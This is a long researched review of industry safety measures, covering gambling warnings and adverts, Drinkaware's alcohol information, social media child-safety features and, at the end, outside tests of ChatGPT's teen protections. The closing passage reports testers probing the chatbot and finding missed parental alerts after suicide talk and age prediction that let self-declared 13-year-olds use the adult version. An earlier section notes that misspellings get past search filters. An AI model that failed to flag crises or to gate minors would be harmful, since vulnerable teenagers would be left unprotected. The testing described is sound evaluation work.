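A more specific message that interrupts play may do slightly better. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* used records from about 70,000 players on a real gambling site to compare a simple pop-up with one that also told players how other people gamble and addressed mistaken beliefs about the game. The share of heavy players who stopped at once was 0.67% with the simple pop-up and 1.39% with the fuller one. Players weren't randomly assigned to the two pop-ups.

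Companies can also weaken a warning by how they display it. In *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) examined the labels about odds that British online operators had to provide. Most operators used "sludge", design that makes useful information harder to find or understand. They worded the warnings confusingly, set them in small type and put them on obscure help screens.

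### Adverts and the urge to gamble

Gambling companies also make television adverts about safer gambling, which usually tell viewers about tools such as deposit limits. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Not always as advertised*, tested such adverts on 2,741 British adults who had gambled online. Participants answered six questions about how much they wanted to gamble, which gave a total score from 0 to 36, then watched one 30-second advert and answered them again.

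The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of advert and used three adverts of each kind. The control adverts were for furniture, instant coffee and wood preservative. Three large gambling companies had made both the ordinary gambling adverts, which offered inducements such as free bets, and the safer gambling adverts. The other two kinds came from GambleAware, a British charity that works to reduce gambling harm. Its 2019 "bet regret" campaign was comic and featured wrestlers. In its 2023 "stigma reduction" campaign, people described how gambling had harmed them.

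| Advert | Urge score before | Urge score after | No urge before | No urge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7.01 | 5.83 | 11% | 35% |
| Ordinary gambling advert | 7.26 | 9.36 | 6% | 5% |
| Company's safer gambling advert | 7.16 | 7.16 | 11% | 22% |
| GambleAware, bet regret | 7.18 | 5.52 | 9% | 32% |
| GambleAware, stigma reduction | 6.68 | 4.57 | 18% | 72% |

Among people who reported at least some urge to gamble, estimates from a statistical model show that the average urge fell after an advert for coffee or furniture, perhaps because urges pass naturally or because the questions made people reflect. The estimated average didn't change after the gambling companies' safer gambling adverts, so these adverts seem to have stopped the urge from fading as it otherwise would have.

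Whether that counts as harm depends on which advert the viewer would otherwise have seen. Replacing an ordinary gambling advert with a safer gambling one is an improvement, since the ordinary ones raised the score by about two points, but replacing a coffee advert with one leaves viewers keener to gamble. Many British gambling companies have committed 20% of their broadcast and digital advertising budgets to safer gambling messages, so it matters whether these messages replace ordinary gambling adverts or are added to them.

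The companies can benefit from these adverts even if gamblers don't. Newall and colleagues point out that the British government's 2023 policy paper on gambling cited the industry's voluntary measures, including safer gambling adverts, as a reason not to adopt the stricter advertising limits of Spain and Belgium. Tobacco companies had hoped their youth programmes would also help them avoid stricter regulation.

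Campaigns that carry a charity's name don't always work either. The bet regret adverts did no better overall than the control adverts, although people at higher risk of gambling harm reported larger falls in their urges to gamble after seeing them. The stigma adverts did better than the control. That may be because people with experience of gambling harm helped design them, but the two campaigns also differed in tone, story and age.

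The study measured people's urge to gamble after a single viewing, so it doesn't show whether the campaigns change actual betting or what happens after repeated viewings. No gambling company funded the study. One of the researchers had earlier received money for his doctorate from the charity GambleAware, which is relevant because one of its campaigns came out best.

### The GambleAware trial

GambleAware commissioned the next experiment, which measured what participants did instead of how they felt. In *Testing Safer Gambling Video Advertising*, Campbell, Mawby and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,013 adults across Great Britain, including people who didn't gamble. They asked participants to imagine opening a video app on a Saturday morning.

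In a mock version of such an app, participants watched a clip about furniture, then either a gardening video (the control) or one of five safer gambling videos. A pop-up then invited them to enter a betting app and claim a free bet. The main outcome was whether they clicked on the pop-up or closed it.

| Video | Made by | Clicked | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Control | 39 of 669 (6%) | | |
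| Top Tips for Positive Play | William Hill | 120 of 671 (18%) | 3.52 | 2.43 to 5.20 |
| Made to Play Safely | 888 | 98 of 669 (15%) | 2.77 | 1.90 to 4.13 |
| Take Time to Think | Betting and Gaming Council, a trade body | 38 of 668 (6%) | 0.97 | 0.61 to 1.55 |
| Play at Your Best | Betfair | 27 of 666 (4%) | 0.68 | 0.41 to 1.12 |
| Magnets | GambleAware | 21 of 670 (3%) | 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.89 |

William Hill's video tripled the share of people who clicked, and 888's video more than doubled it. The videos from the trade body and Betfair made no clear difference. GambleAware's video, part of its stigma campaign, appeared to halve the number of clicks.

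The researchers made five comparisons, so they also corrected for multiple tests. The two backfire effects were still clearly significant after the correction. The effect of GambleAware's video was no longer significant, because its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the video had no effect, rose from 0.02 to 0.11. The summary report still presents the charity's video as protective, and the corrected figure appears only in the technical report. The campaign has some other support, because it also reduced urges in the experiment by Newall and colleagues.

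The mock app offered safer gambling tools as well as the free bet, so the researchers could check whether people had clicked because the videos persuaded them to look for deposit limits. Of the 130 people who entered the app after William Hill's video, 116 took the free bet and two went to the tools.

The backfire effects look somewhat smaller once a second pop-up is counted. Anyone who closed the first pop-up saw a wildlife clip and then the same pop-up again. This time 28 people in the control group clicked, compared with ten who had seen William Hill's video and nine who had seen 888's. Across both pop-ups, 10% of the control group clicked, compared with 19% of the William Hill group and 16% of the 888 group. The videos may have led some people to click sooner who would have clicked anyway, but most of the gap between the groups remained.

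The increase was concentrated among the people who most need protection from gambling harm. A score of 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard set of nine questions, indicates problem gambling. Among participants who scored that high, 34% clicked after William Hill's video and 29% after 888's, compared with 13% in the control group. William Hill's video also drew clicks from 34% of people aged 18 to 34, compared with 8% in the control group, but made no difference among people over 55. Each subgroup had only about 100 to 210 people, and the researchers didn't test the differences between subgroups for statistical significance.

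We can't infer from the trial how much money real gamblers would have lost, because participants staked nothing and everything happened within minutes of one viewing. The researchers thought it unethical to offer real bets to people who might have a gambling problem. We also can't infer how many of the industry's videos backfire, because the researchers didn't pick the videos at random. They tried ten from a list of 20 supplied by GambleAware on 100 people, then chose five for variety. They included William Hill's partly because it had looked likely to backfire.

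GambleAware was also testing its own video against gambling companies' videos, which its staff helped choose. Because the charity makes warnings, it had an interest in finding that they work best when they come from outside the industry. But it also had a reason not to embarrass the industry, because it depended on the industry's donations at the time. A statutory levy has since replaced those donations. The trial was an independent evaluation of the companies' videos, but not of the charity's. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published the counts, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

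### Why would a safer gambling video encourage gambling?

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the William Hill and 888 videos presented gambling as harmless fun and promoted the companies' brands. The William Hill video used jokes and football to deliver five tips, and one woman said its main message was "a company to consider if you wish to make a bet". The 888 video had upbeat music and flashy visuals, and many viewers took it for an ordinary advert.

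Newall and colleagues had already pointed out that companies' safer gambling adverts use the same logos and colours as their ordinary ones, which may set off a craving regardless of the message.

The survey that followed the trial partly supports this explanation. Of the people who saw 888's video, 45% agreed that it suggested gambling is harmless fun, compared with 38% for William Hill's and 15% for GambleAware's. But Betfair's video didn't backfire, even though its figure was 39%. It also made slightly more people say they wanted to gamble than William Hill's did. The researchers think Betfair's video didn't backfire because its style was plain and clear, but they proposed this only after the trial, having predicted that the video would increase clicks.

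The survey answers are also noisy. A quarter of the control group, who watched a video about gardening, agreed that it suggested gambling is harmless fun.

To find the cause, researchers would have to show the same video with and without the logo, or with a serious and a cheerful soundtrack. Campbell and colleagues recommend such experiments. If branding is the problem, removing the logo would be cheap, but a company has a reason to resist because a safer gambling advert with its logo still advertises the company.

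Some governments no longer leave the wording of safer gambling messages to the industry. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues observe in *99% of gamblers lose in the long run* that messages designed by independent bodies, such as Australia's "Chances are you're about to lose", are increasingly replacing slogans like "Take time to think". The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British research organisation that ran its own trial of safer gambling messages, found many current messages too generic.

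Even a good safer-gambling message must compete with a great deal of gambling advertising. Researchers at the University of Bristol estimate that the industry spends more than £1.5 billion a year on paid advertising. The Bet Regret campaign spent £3.3 million in 2019, about 0.22% of that.

### What Drinkaware tells the public about alcohol

Researchers studying the alcohol industry's campaigns have mostly examined whether the information is accurate and complete. Much of this research concerns Drinkaware, a British charity that runs campaigns and publishes advice about drinking. The Portman Group, a body set up by drinks companies, established the charity in 2004, and it became a separate organisation in 2006. Industry representatives originally held half the seats on its board. They lost them after a review in 2013, but the industry still provides more than 90% of the charity's money.

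*Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019) compared 23 industry-funded websites and apps, including Drinkaware's, with 19 public health websites. British guidelines advise women not to drink at all during pregnancy, because alcohol can damage the baby's brain and other organs, and researchers have not established a safe amount.

| Content | Industry-funded | Public health |
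|---|---|---|
| Gives information on fetal alcohol syndrome | 43% | 89% |
| States that no amount of alcohol is safe in pregnancy | 70% | 95% |
| Warns about drinking early in pregnancy | 9% | 58% |
| Tells women directly not to drink | 17% | 47% |
| Emphasises scientific uncertainty | 30% | 0% |

The industry-funded group included pages run by Heineken, Bacardi and other producers, so these percentages don't describe Drinkaware alone. The researchers criticised Drinkaware's website for saying that trustworthy advice on drinking in pregnancy can be hard to find, and for putting some of its own advice under the heading "Choosing what is right for you". But that section also quoted an adviser from the Royal College of Midwives who recommended abstinence, so a woman who read it would have found the right advice, though under a heading that suggested drinking was a matter of personal choice.

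Six years later, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Do alcohol industry-funded organisations act to correct misinformation?*, returned to seven of the organisations. They found no pregnancy advice for consumers on two of the websites. Drinkaware's British site had a pregnancy page covering miscarriage, fertility and fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, the range of lifelong conditions that drinking in pregnancy can cause. But when the researchers searched the site for "pregnancy", the advice came second, below Drinkaware's rebuttal of newspaper coverage of the 2019 study.

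Mitchell and colleagues use "misinformation" more broadly than most readers would expect, to include omissions, poor search results and badly placed information. Putting a rebuttal above medical advice is a bad choice for a health charity, but it isn't a false statement about alcohol.

The omissions in school materials are more serious. *Distilling the curriculum* (van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues, 2022) examined lessons that Drinkaware offered for pupils aged nine to 14. A later article, *Alcohol industry conflicts of interest* (Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and Knai, 2025), reports that a Drinkaware lesson on the risks of alcohol left out cancer, and that other material left out fetal alcohol spectrum disorder.

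All of these studies measured content, not drinking. Lim and colleagues suggest that the omissions may "nudge" women towards continuing to drink while pregnant, which is plausible but untested. Mitchell and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which women who drank during pregnancy were more likely than abstainers to have got information from written or online sources. But the survey didn't separate industry material from other sources, and women who drink may have more reason to look the subject up. Petticrew and his co-authors want researchers to calculate how many cancers result from industry misinformation, but that first requires evidence that the information changes how much people drink.

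### The reply from Drinkaware's advisers

Drinkaware has disputed these findings since an earlier study criticised its information on cancer. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), all staff or advisers of the charity, argued in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website* that the critics had ignored much of the site's content and how prominently it presented the risks.

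The fullest published defence came from seven members of Drinkaware's medical advisory panel, Sim, Chick and colleagues (2020), in *The Milbank Quarterly*. They were responding to a paper in which Petticrew's team accused industry-funded bodies of using "dark nudges" (cues that encourage drinking) and sludge. The advisers wrote that donors have no say over how Drinkaware spends their money, and that the largest share comes from supermarkets, not drinks manufacturers. They said they regularly review criticism of the charity and recommend corrections, and had found no evidence of intentional dark nudges or of sludge. They also objected that the paper hadn't compared Drinkaware with any public body or other charity.

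Petticrew, Maani and colleagues (2020) replied that one can identify misinformation without a comparison group, and complained that the advisers hadn't addressed the specific findings. They also cited a comparison of Twitter posts, *Alcohol Industry CSR Organisations* (2019), which found that industry-funded bodies, including Drinkaware, were less likely than others to post about cancer, alcohol advertising or rules on price.

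The advisers were right that a comparison is useful. A health website can omit a risk through carelessness, and only comparing similar websites can show whether industry-funded ones do it more often. But the pregnancy study had already made that comparison, and the industry-funded sites did worse. The supermarket point is weak because supermarkets also profit from selling alcohol.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The advisers receive disclosed annual payments from Drinkaware. The critics describe their findings as replicated, but much of the replication comes from one circle of researchers, and three of the five people who wrote the 2025 follow-up had also worked on the 2019 study. A team with no ties to either side, judging the web pages without knowing who had paid for them, would do more to settle the dispute than another exchange of letters.

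### Drink Free Days

In 2018 Drinkaware joined Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, in a campaign called Drink Free Days. It encouraged people aged 40 to 64 to go without alcohol on some days each week. The campaign ran on radio and online in autumn 2018 and again in early 2019, and offered phone apps as well as materials for local councils.

The partnership divided public health officials, and Public Health England paid for a review. The resulting article, *Local Government Stakeholder Perceptions of Legitimacy and Conflict of Interest*, drew on 21 interviews and a survey of the directors of public health in English local authorities. Only 25 of the 118 directors' offices answered the survey, and those with strong views may have been most likely to reply.

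Of the 25, 11 had promoted the campaign and 13 hadn't. Ten thought it wrong for the agency to work with Drinkaware on it, while six thought it legitimate. One director told the interviewers that colleagues had been "horrified" and that the office had written to others asking them not to take part. Supporters tended to be pragmatic, since their budgets had shrunk and they feared there would be no campaign without Drinkaware's help.

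Most of the officials had few objections to the content, which they thought reflected official drinking guidelines. But one worried that people who took two days off drinking might feel entitled to drink on the other five. Twenty-nine percent said the campaign would help people change their habits, 21% said it wouldn't and 33% weren't sure.

Those are officials' guesses, and the study didn't measure anyone's drinking. The paper still refers to the "ineffectiveness" of such campaigns, which its data can't show. The data do provide evidence that industry money can reduce a campaign's reach. Five of the 25 respondents said Drinkaware's involvement had affected their decision about whether to promote Drink Free Days, and four of those five did not support it.

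## Do social media companies' child safety tools work?

In an outside test published in June 2026, only 35 of 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube worked as advertised and were easy enough for a child to use. The researchers used invented accounts, so they couldn't measure whether those 35 features protect real children. The few results on real teenagers come mostly from the companies' own research, which became public through lawsuits. These results suggest that time limits and parental supervision make little difference to how much teenagers use these apps, though the evidence on supervision is weak.

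### The 2026 audit

The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, carried out the test. It took seven months, from December 2025 to June 2026, and had support from Heat Initiative, a child safety non-profit, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*

The researchers began by reading hundreds of company statements about safety features, and often found the promises vaguely worded. Lexie Matsumoto, a graduate student who worked on the audit, gave the example of "We make it difficult", with no description of the measures (*Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) covered 352 press releases and safety blogs from the same four platforms between 2019 and 2024,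 more than one a week.

The team then asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, according to its own summary, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, published by the Social Science Research Council. A feature had to pass both tests. A filter that worked perfectly failed if no child would ever find it, as did a prominent one that a child could easily get round.

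The researchers created some accounts with the birthdates of minors and others with the birthdates of adults aged 25 or older. *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, a CNN report by Duffy, describes three tests. The researchers used the apps as an ordinary teenager would, to see whether the safety features appeared. They also tried to get round the features as a teenager might, and used the adult accounts to try to get past the limits on messaging minors.

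The tests covered only features that apply to young users directly or that young users can turn on themselves. They didn't cover parental controls, so the results can't be applied to ChatGPT's linked accounts.

| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| All four | 86 | 51 | 59% |

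The failure counts for Instagram and YouTube come from the percentages Duffy reported. A chart in Northeastern Global News' *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* instead shows 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube. Those numbers are probably wrong, because they bring the total to 50 rather than 51. They also put YouTube's failure rate at 45%, but Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* reported that every platform failed at least half the time.

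The table is a poor guide to which app is safest. Each feature counts equally, so a reminder to be polite has the same weight as a block on messages from strangers. Snapchat had only 11 features in the test, so one more success would have cut its failure rate by nine percentage points. A company could also improve its score by advertising many trivial features that work.

### Missing, broken and buried

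The researchers sorted the failures into three groups. They called a feature "missing" if they couldn't trigger it even by following the company's description. Nine features were missing, including an Instagram prompt that should ask people to reconsider a hurtful comment before posting it. The researchers posted insults from one teen account to another, including "no body likes you", and no prompt appeared. Instagram replied that the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two people follow each other. If so, the feature exists but doesn't cover bullying between classmates who follow each other.

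A feature counted as "broken" if it existed but failed in a way that defeated its purpose, or if a teenager could get round it with almost no effort. This was the largest group, with 34 features. Many relied on lists of blocked words, which a spelling mistake could defeat. On TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, for example, a search for "eating disorser" could get past the block on "eating disorder". Instagram's search bar also suggested misspelled versions as the researchers typed.

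After a teen account had searched for material about eating disorders and self-harm, TikTok's search feature suggested further searches such as "how to pretend to eat your food" and "razor blade skin". This is worse than a block that fails, because the suggestions could lead a teenager to material they hadn't thought to look for.

"Buried" features were too deep in the settings, or too hard to set up, for an average child to use. A hypothetical example is a comment filter that is off until a teenager opens four menus and types in a list of words to block. Twelve of the broken features were also buried, and another eight were only buried. If those eight otherwise did what the companies described, 43 of the 86 features, or half, technically worked.

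Some kinds of protection did much worse than others. On all four platforms, every feature meant to stop users from mistreating each other failed. Among the features against compulsive use, such as time limits and break reminders, only one in three succeeded. On Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, users could snooze the break reminder and go back to the feed. When a teen account on YouTube reached its 60-minute limit for short videos, the app offered a link to change the limit and a button to ignore it for the day.

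Snapchat said in 2023 that a teenager would appear in another user's search results or friend suggestions only if the two had several friends in common. But the researchers' adult accounts could find a teen account by searching for its username and then send it a friend request and messages. Once the teen account accepted the request, everything the adult had already sent became visible, with no warning. Reporters at The New York Times got the same result nearly a month after the researchers told Snapchat about the problem.

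The Star reports that the Times replicated many of the findings, which matters because a single team testing with its own accounts can make mistakes or describe the tools unfairly. The Times also found that TikTok had partly fixed its search suggestions by late June, after hearing from the researchers. The harmful suggestions were gone, but after a few searches about dieting, a teen account's page of suggested content still filled with posts that praised not eating.

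### What worked

The successful features had something in common. Many of them required nothing from the child.

Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default, so strangers can't see their posts unless the teenager accepts them as followers. This works, which is consistent with research on defaults, because people tend to leave settings as they find them.

TikTok puts children who give an age under 13 into TikTok for Younger Users, where they can watch videos but can't search, comment or send messages. They also can't sign up again on the same device with an older birthdate. Because these accounts have no messaging, TikTok doesn't need software to recognise predators in order to stop them from messaging the children. But all of this depends on the child giving a true age the first time.

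Laura Edelson, the Northeastern computer scientist who led the audit, told Northeastern Global News that the main lesson was to make the default experience the safest one. She said that for the youngest users, removing a risky service works better than keeping it and trying to add safeguards.

The researchers also rated YouTube's restrictions on searches for dangerous content as a success. They confirmed that adults on Instagram can't start a conversation with a teenager who doesn't follow them, but considered this protection compromised because the adult can reply freely if the teenager writes first.

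Parental controls protect only the families who set them up, and companies may be relying on them more. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* describes research which found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls, reversing an earlier trend.

### How the companies replied

A Meta spokesperson called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and said most of its criticisms either misrepresented the features or lacked evidence. Snap said many of the findings came from people deliberately trying to bypass its protections, and that users don't typically behave this way. TikTok said its own review had confirmed that the features worked as intended, and that its teen accounts have more than 50 features and settings switched on automatically. YouTube said 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts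 agreed that the tools made them confident their child was in a safer environment.

YouTube's figure measures parents' confidence, which is good news if the tools work. If they don't, most of these parents have been falsely reassured. TikTok's figure only counts features and settings.

Snap is right that an adult who searches for a teenager's username isn't a typical user, but a rule on contact with strangers is meant to stop exactly that kind of person, so the test was fair. The objection is stronger for features aimed at teenagers themselves, because a filter may help those who never try to get around it. But misspelling a word takes no skill, and teenagers do it by accident.

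Meta made a good point about the "missing" features. The researchers never saw Instagram's warning screens for sensitive content, but Meta said their feeds may not have contained any. Failing to trigger a feature is weaker evidence against it than seeing it malfunction. But only nine features were "missing", and even if all nine had passed, 42 of the 86 features would still have failed.

Much of the rest of the dispute is about what a feature is for. Meta doesn't deny that an adult can message a teenager who wrote first. It says the teenager has shown a wish to connect, so the feature is working as intended. Meta and YouTube also said that reminders a user can snooze work as intended, and pointed out that young users can't dismiss time limits set through parental controls. Both sides can be right about the facts, because the companies judge a feature by whether it works as designed, while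 the researchers judge it by whether it reduces the danger it was advertised as reducing. The researchers' standard is more useful to parents, since someone who grooms children can persuade a teenager to send the first message.

Meta also said that teenagers with its Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. These are claims about outcomes, which the audit did not measure. If Meta published the data and the comparison behind these claims, outsiders could check whether the accounts caused the improvement.

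### The earlier report on Instagram

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically put teenagers into more restrictive settings, in September 2024. A year later, researchers and campaigners published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report from the American child advocacy group Fairplay. Its conclusions were similar to those of the 2026 audit.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive and whistleblower, tested Meta's child safety tools in March 2025 using his own Teen Accounts. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group, worked with him to check the results in June and July. Fairplay says the tests covered 47 of the 53 safety tools listed on Meta's website.

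Each of the 47 tools received a colour rating. Thirty (64%) were red because they no longer existed or didn't work. Nine were yellow because they reduced harm but had limitations. Only eight (17%) were green, meaning that they worked as Meta described. According to *Meta's safety features fail teens, child safety groups find*, the tools that worked included a "quiet mode" that holds back notifications at night and a rule that parents must approve changes to a child's settings.

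Russell reported in *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says* that Meta said the report misstated how its tools work and didn't reflect how millions of parents and teenagers use them. Meta also said it had placed hundreds of millions of teenagers in the more restrictive accounts. That figure means more than usual because the protections are on by default, so those teenagers do have the settings, but it doesn't measure harm.

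The 17% of Instagram tools that worked in 2025 and the 34% that passed in 2026 aren't comparable, so they don't show that Instagram improved. The 2025 team tested more tools, including some that Meta had discontinued. It also rated at least one tool for parents, while the 2026 team left parental controls out. The 2025 ratings included a middle category for tools that partly worked, which the 2026 team's pass-or-fail ratings lacked.

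The two reports are also not fully independent of each other. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026) explains that Cybersecurity for Democracy is now called the Cybersafety Research Center, and that Béjar is a fellow there. Béjar and the centre's co-founder, Damon McCoy, were both witnesses in New Mexico's case against Meta. Two of the groups behind the 2025 report were founded by parents who believe that social media contributed to their children's deaths.

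None of these people depends on Meta's money, so both reports are independent evaluations of its tools. But several of them had publicly opposed Meta before the 2026 audit came out, and whether a feature is "buried" is partly a matter of opinion. The most trustworthy results are those anyone can repeat in a few minutes, such as the misspelled searches.

### What TikTok measured

An audit using test accounts can show that teenagers can dismiss a time limit, but not how many do or whether the limit still leads some of them to stop. TikTok had an answer to that question, which a lawsuit made public.

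In 2023 TikTok gave every user under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. A teenager who reaches it can enter a passcode and keep using the app. Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company in 2024, says in his complaint that TikTok tested the tool and found that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

Teenagers' average daily viewing fell by 1.5 minutes, or 1.4%. The average was still well above the 60-minute limit, so teenagers must have done a lot of viewing after the prompt. A small average fall can hide a larger benefit for a few people. For example, the average would also have fallen by 1.5 minutes if one teenager in 40 had cut an hour from their day and the limit had made no difference to the other 39.

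The complaint also alleges that TikTok's first measure of the tool's success was whether it improved public trust in the company through media coverage. Tobacco companies had likewise judged their youth programmes by their effect on public opinion and legislation. The plaintiff chose which internal documents to quote, and TikTok has said that the complaint takes outdated documents out of context. That objection is weaker against the figures on minutes, because a 1.5-minute fall is small in any context.

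Meta once tested a remedy that had more effect. In Project Daisy, Facebook and Instagram hid the number of likes on other people's posts to relieve the stress that teenagers felt about their own counts. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper based on internal Meta documents, reports that likes became less important to teenagers in the tests, but that measures of revenue, advertising and engagement fell. Instagram later offered hidden likes as an opt-in setting. The tests' result doesn't establish that teenagers' mental health improved, but it is a measured effect on the problem Meta set out to solve.

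### Project MYST

The companies often respond to criticism of their teen features by pointing to parental controls, which the 2026 audit didn't cover. Project MYST, the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends survey, provides some evidence on parental supervision. Meta and the University of Chicago followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta didn't publish the study, but lawyers for New Mexico obtained it and discussed it in court in February 2026.

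The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports testimony from Anna Lembke, a Stanford addiction psychiatrist, that one in three teenagers and one in ten parents surveyed had reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms. The state's lawyers highlighted a finding that parental monitoring was not linked to the survey's measures of teenagers' attention or their ability to regulate it. Teenagers who had experienced trauma were more likely to report problematic use.

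New Mexico was paying Lembke $1,000 an hour to testify, and she and the lawyers chose passages that helped the state's case. Meta's involvement makes the result more believable in one respect, since the company had no reason to want a finding that parents' efforts don't help.

The larger problem is that MYST was a survey, not an experiment. Lembke herself told the jury that children who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents trying to manage their use. If heavy use leads to supervision, supervision could have a real benefit that doesn't show up in the survey.

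Suppose, for example, that half of all teenagers are at high risk of compulsive use. Without supervision, 50% of the high-risk teenagers and 20% of the others use social media compulsively. Supervision cuts these figures to 30% and 10%. But parents mostly supervise the children they are worried about.

| Group | High-risk teenagers who use compulsively | Other teenagers who use compulsively | Total |
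|---|---|---|---|
| 100 supervised teenagers | 24 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 26 |
| 100 unsupervised teenagers | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 26 |

A survey of these 200 teenagers would find no link between supervision and compulsive use, even though supervision had prevented many cases.

Monitoring is also broader than parental controls. The American Bazaar summarised MYST as showing that supervision and controls such as time limits had little effect, but the passage the lawyers highlighted concerns monitoring in general, which could include asking a child about their day. A time limit that a child can't dismiss might work better than that. MYST gives good reason to doubt that parental supervision solves the problem, and is good evidence against blaming heavy use on careless parents, but it doesn't show that parental controls are useless.

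Anneke Buffone, a psychologist who worked at Meta until January 2026, told The New York Times that parents often feel ashamed because companies give them inadequate tools while implying that they should be able to protect their children.

### The Los Angeles trial

MYST also came up in Los Angeles, in the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, and the last two settled before trial.

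In a social media addiction trial, lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly told the jury about the safety features that let people monitor and adjust their use (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). On 25 March 2026, the jury nevertheless found both companies liable for designing their platforms negligently and failing to warn users of the dangers (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The damages came to $6 million. Meta's share was $4.2 million, and the share of Google, which owns YouTube, was $1.8 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

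The verdict isn't final. The judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

Later cases have resolved less. One other plaintiff dropped similar claims against Meta, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*. The second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended during or soon after jury selection. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Snap followed on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

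The jurors in Kaley's case had to decide whether negligent design was a substantial factor in harming one person, not whether time limits or parental controls work in general. Their verdict can't replace an experiment, but it does show that offering safety features may not protect a company in court.

The lawsuits have also changed some of the tools. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change how its platforms operate, in a settlement with 48 states. Henry's *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?* reports that the new default settings include time caps, overnight blocks, hidden likes and no autoplay. Likes will be hidden unless the user decides otherwise, much as in the Project Daisy tests.

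New Mexico, which had won $375 million from Meta in a separate trial, stayed out of the settlement. The judge in its case ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. That is about three hours a day, well above the 107 minutes that teenagers in TikTok's test averaged, so a cap at that level would affect only the heaviest users, who may need it most.

### When a tool works but the harm continues

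The misspelled searches and TikTok's time limit are both failures, but they need different solutions. A search filter that misses "eating disorser" has a technical fault that engineers can fix, and outsiders can check the repair by repeating the search. TikTok removed its worst search suggestions within weeks of hearing about them.

The time limit, by contrast, worked as designed. After 60 minutes it appeared and asked for a passcode, and teenagers entered the passcode and kept watching. Better engineering wouldn't help, because the weakness is the decision to let users continue so easily. A company can truthfully say that such a tool works as intended, and an auditor who checks only whether it matches its description would have to pass it.

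The 2026 researchers caught some of these cases because they also asked whether a teenager could easily get around a feature. But a feature that teenagers can't get around may still fail to reduce harm, and the researchers' method wouldn't detect that. A teenager who can't dismiss Instagram's time limit can open YouTube, and one who can't search for diet tips may get them from friends.

To find out whether these tools work, researchers would need to run a randomised experiment on a time limit that teenagers can't dismiss, and measure how long they spend on their phones and how well they sleep. TikTok and Meta could each test such a limit on their own apps. But neither can see how long a teenager spends on the other's apps, so families would have to agree to share data from the phones themselves.

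## Do AI chatbot companies' protections for teenagers and distressed users work?

Some of the protections worked in outside tests in 2026. ChatGPT generally refused sexual roleplay with teenagers, but parents often received no alert when a simulated teenager talked about suicide. OpenAI's age prediction left testers in the adult version for a week, even when they said they were 13. Researchers have studied what the chatbot writes and which alerts arrive, but they haven't measured whether any of these features reduces harm.

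Most of this testing concerns ChatGPT. Character.AI and Meta went further and stopped minors from chatting with their chatbots that play characters.

### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

The fullest test comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. Its researchers ran a full set of tests on teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in July and early August 2026, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and ran the same prompts again once the new mode reached the accounts. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

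Several protections worked. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that the chatbot's answers in a crisis were often shorter and more focused than before the launch, and that it mostly avoided follow-up questions that would prolong a conversation. It also more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

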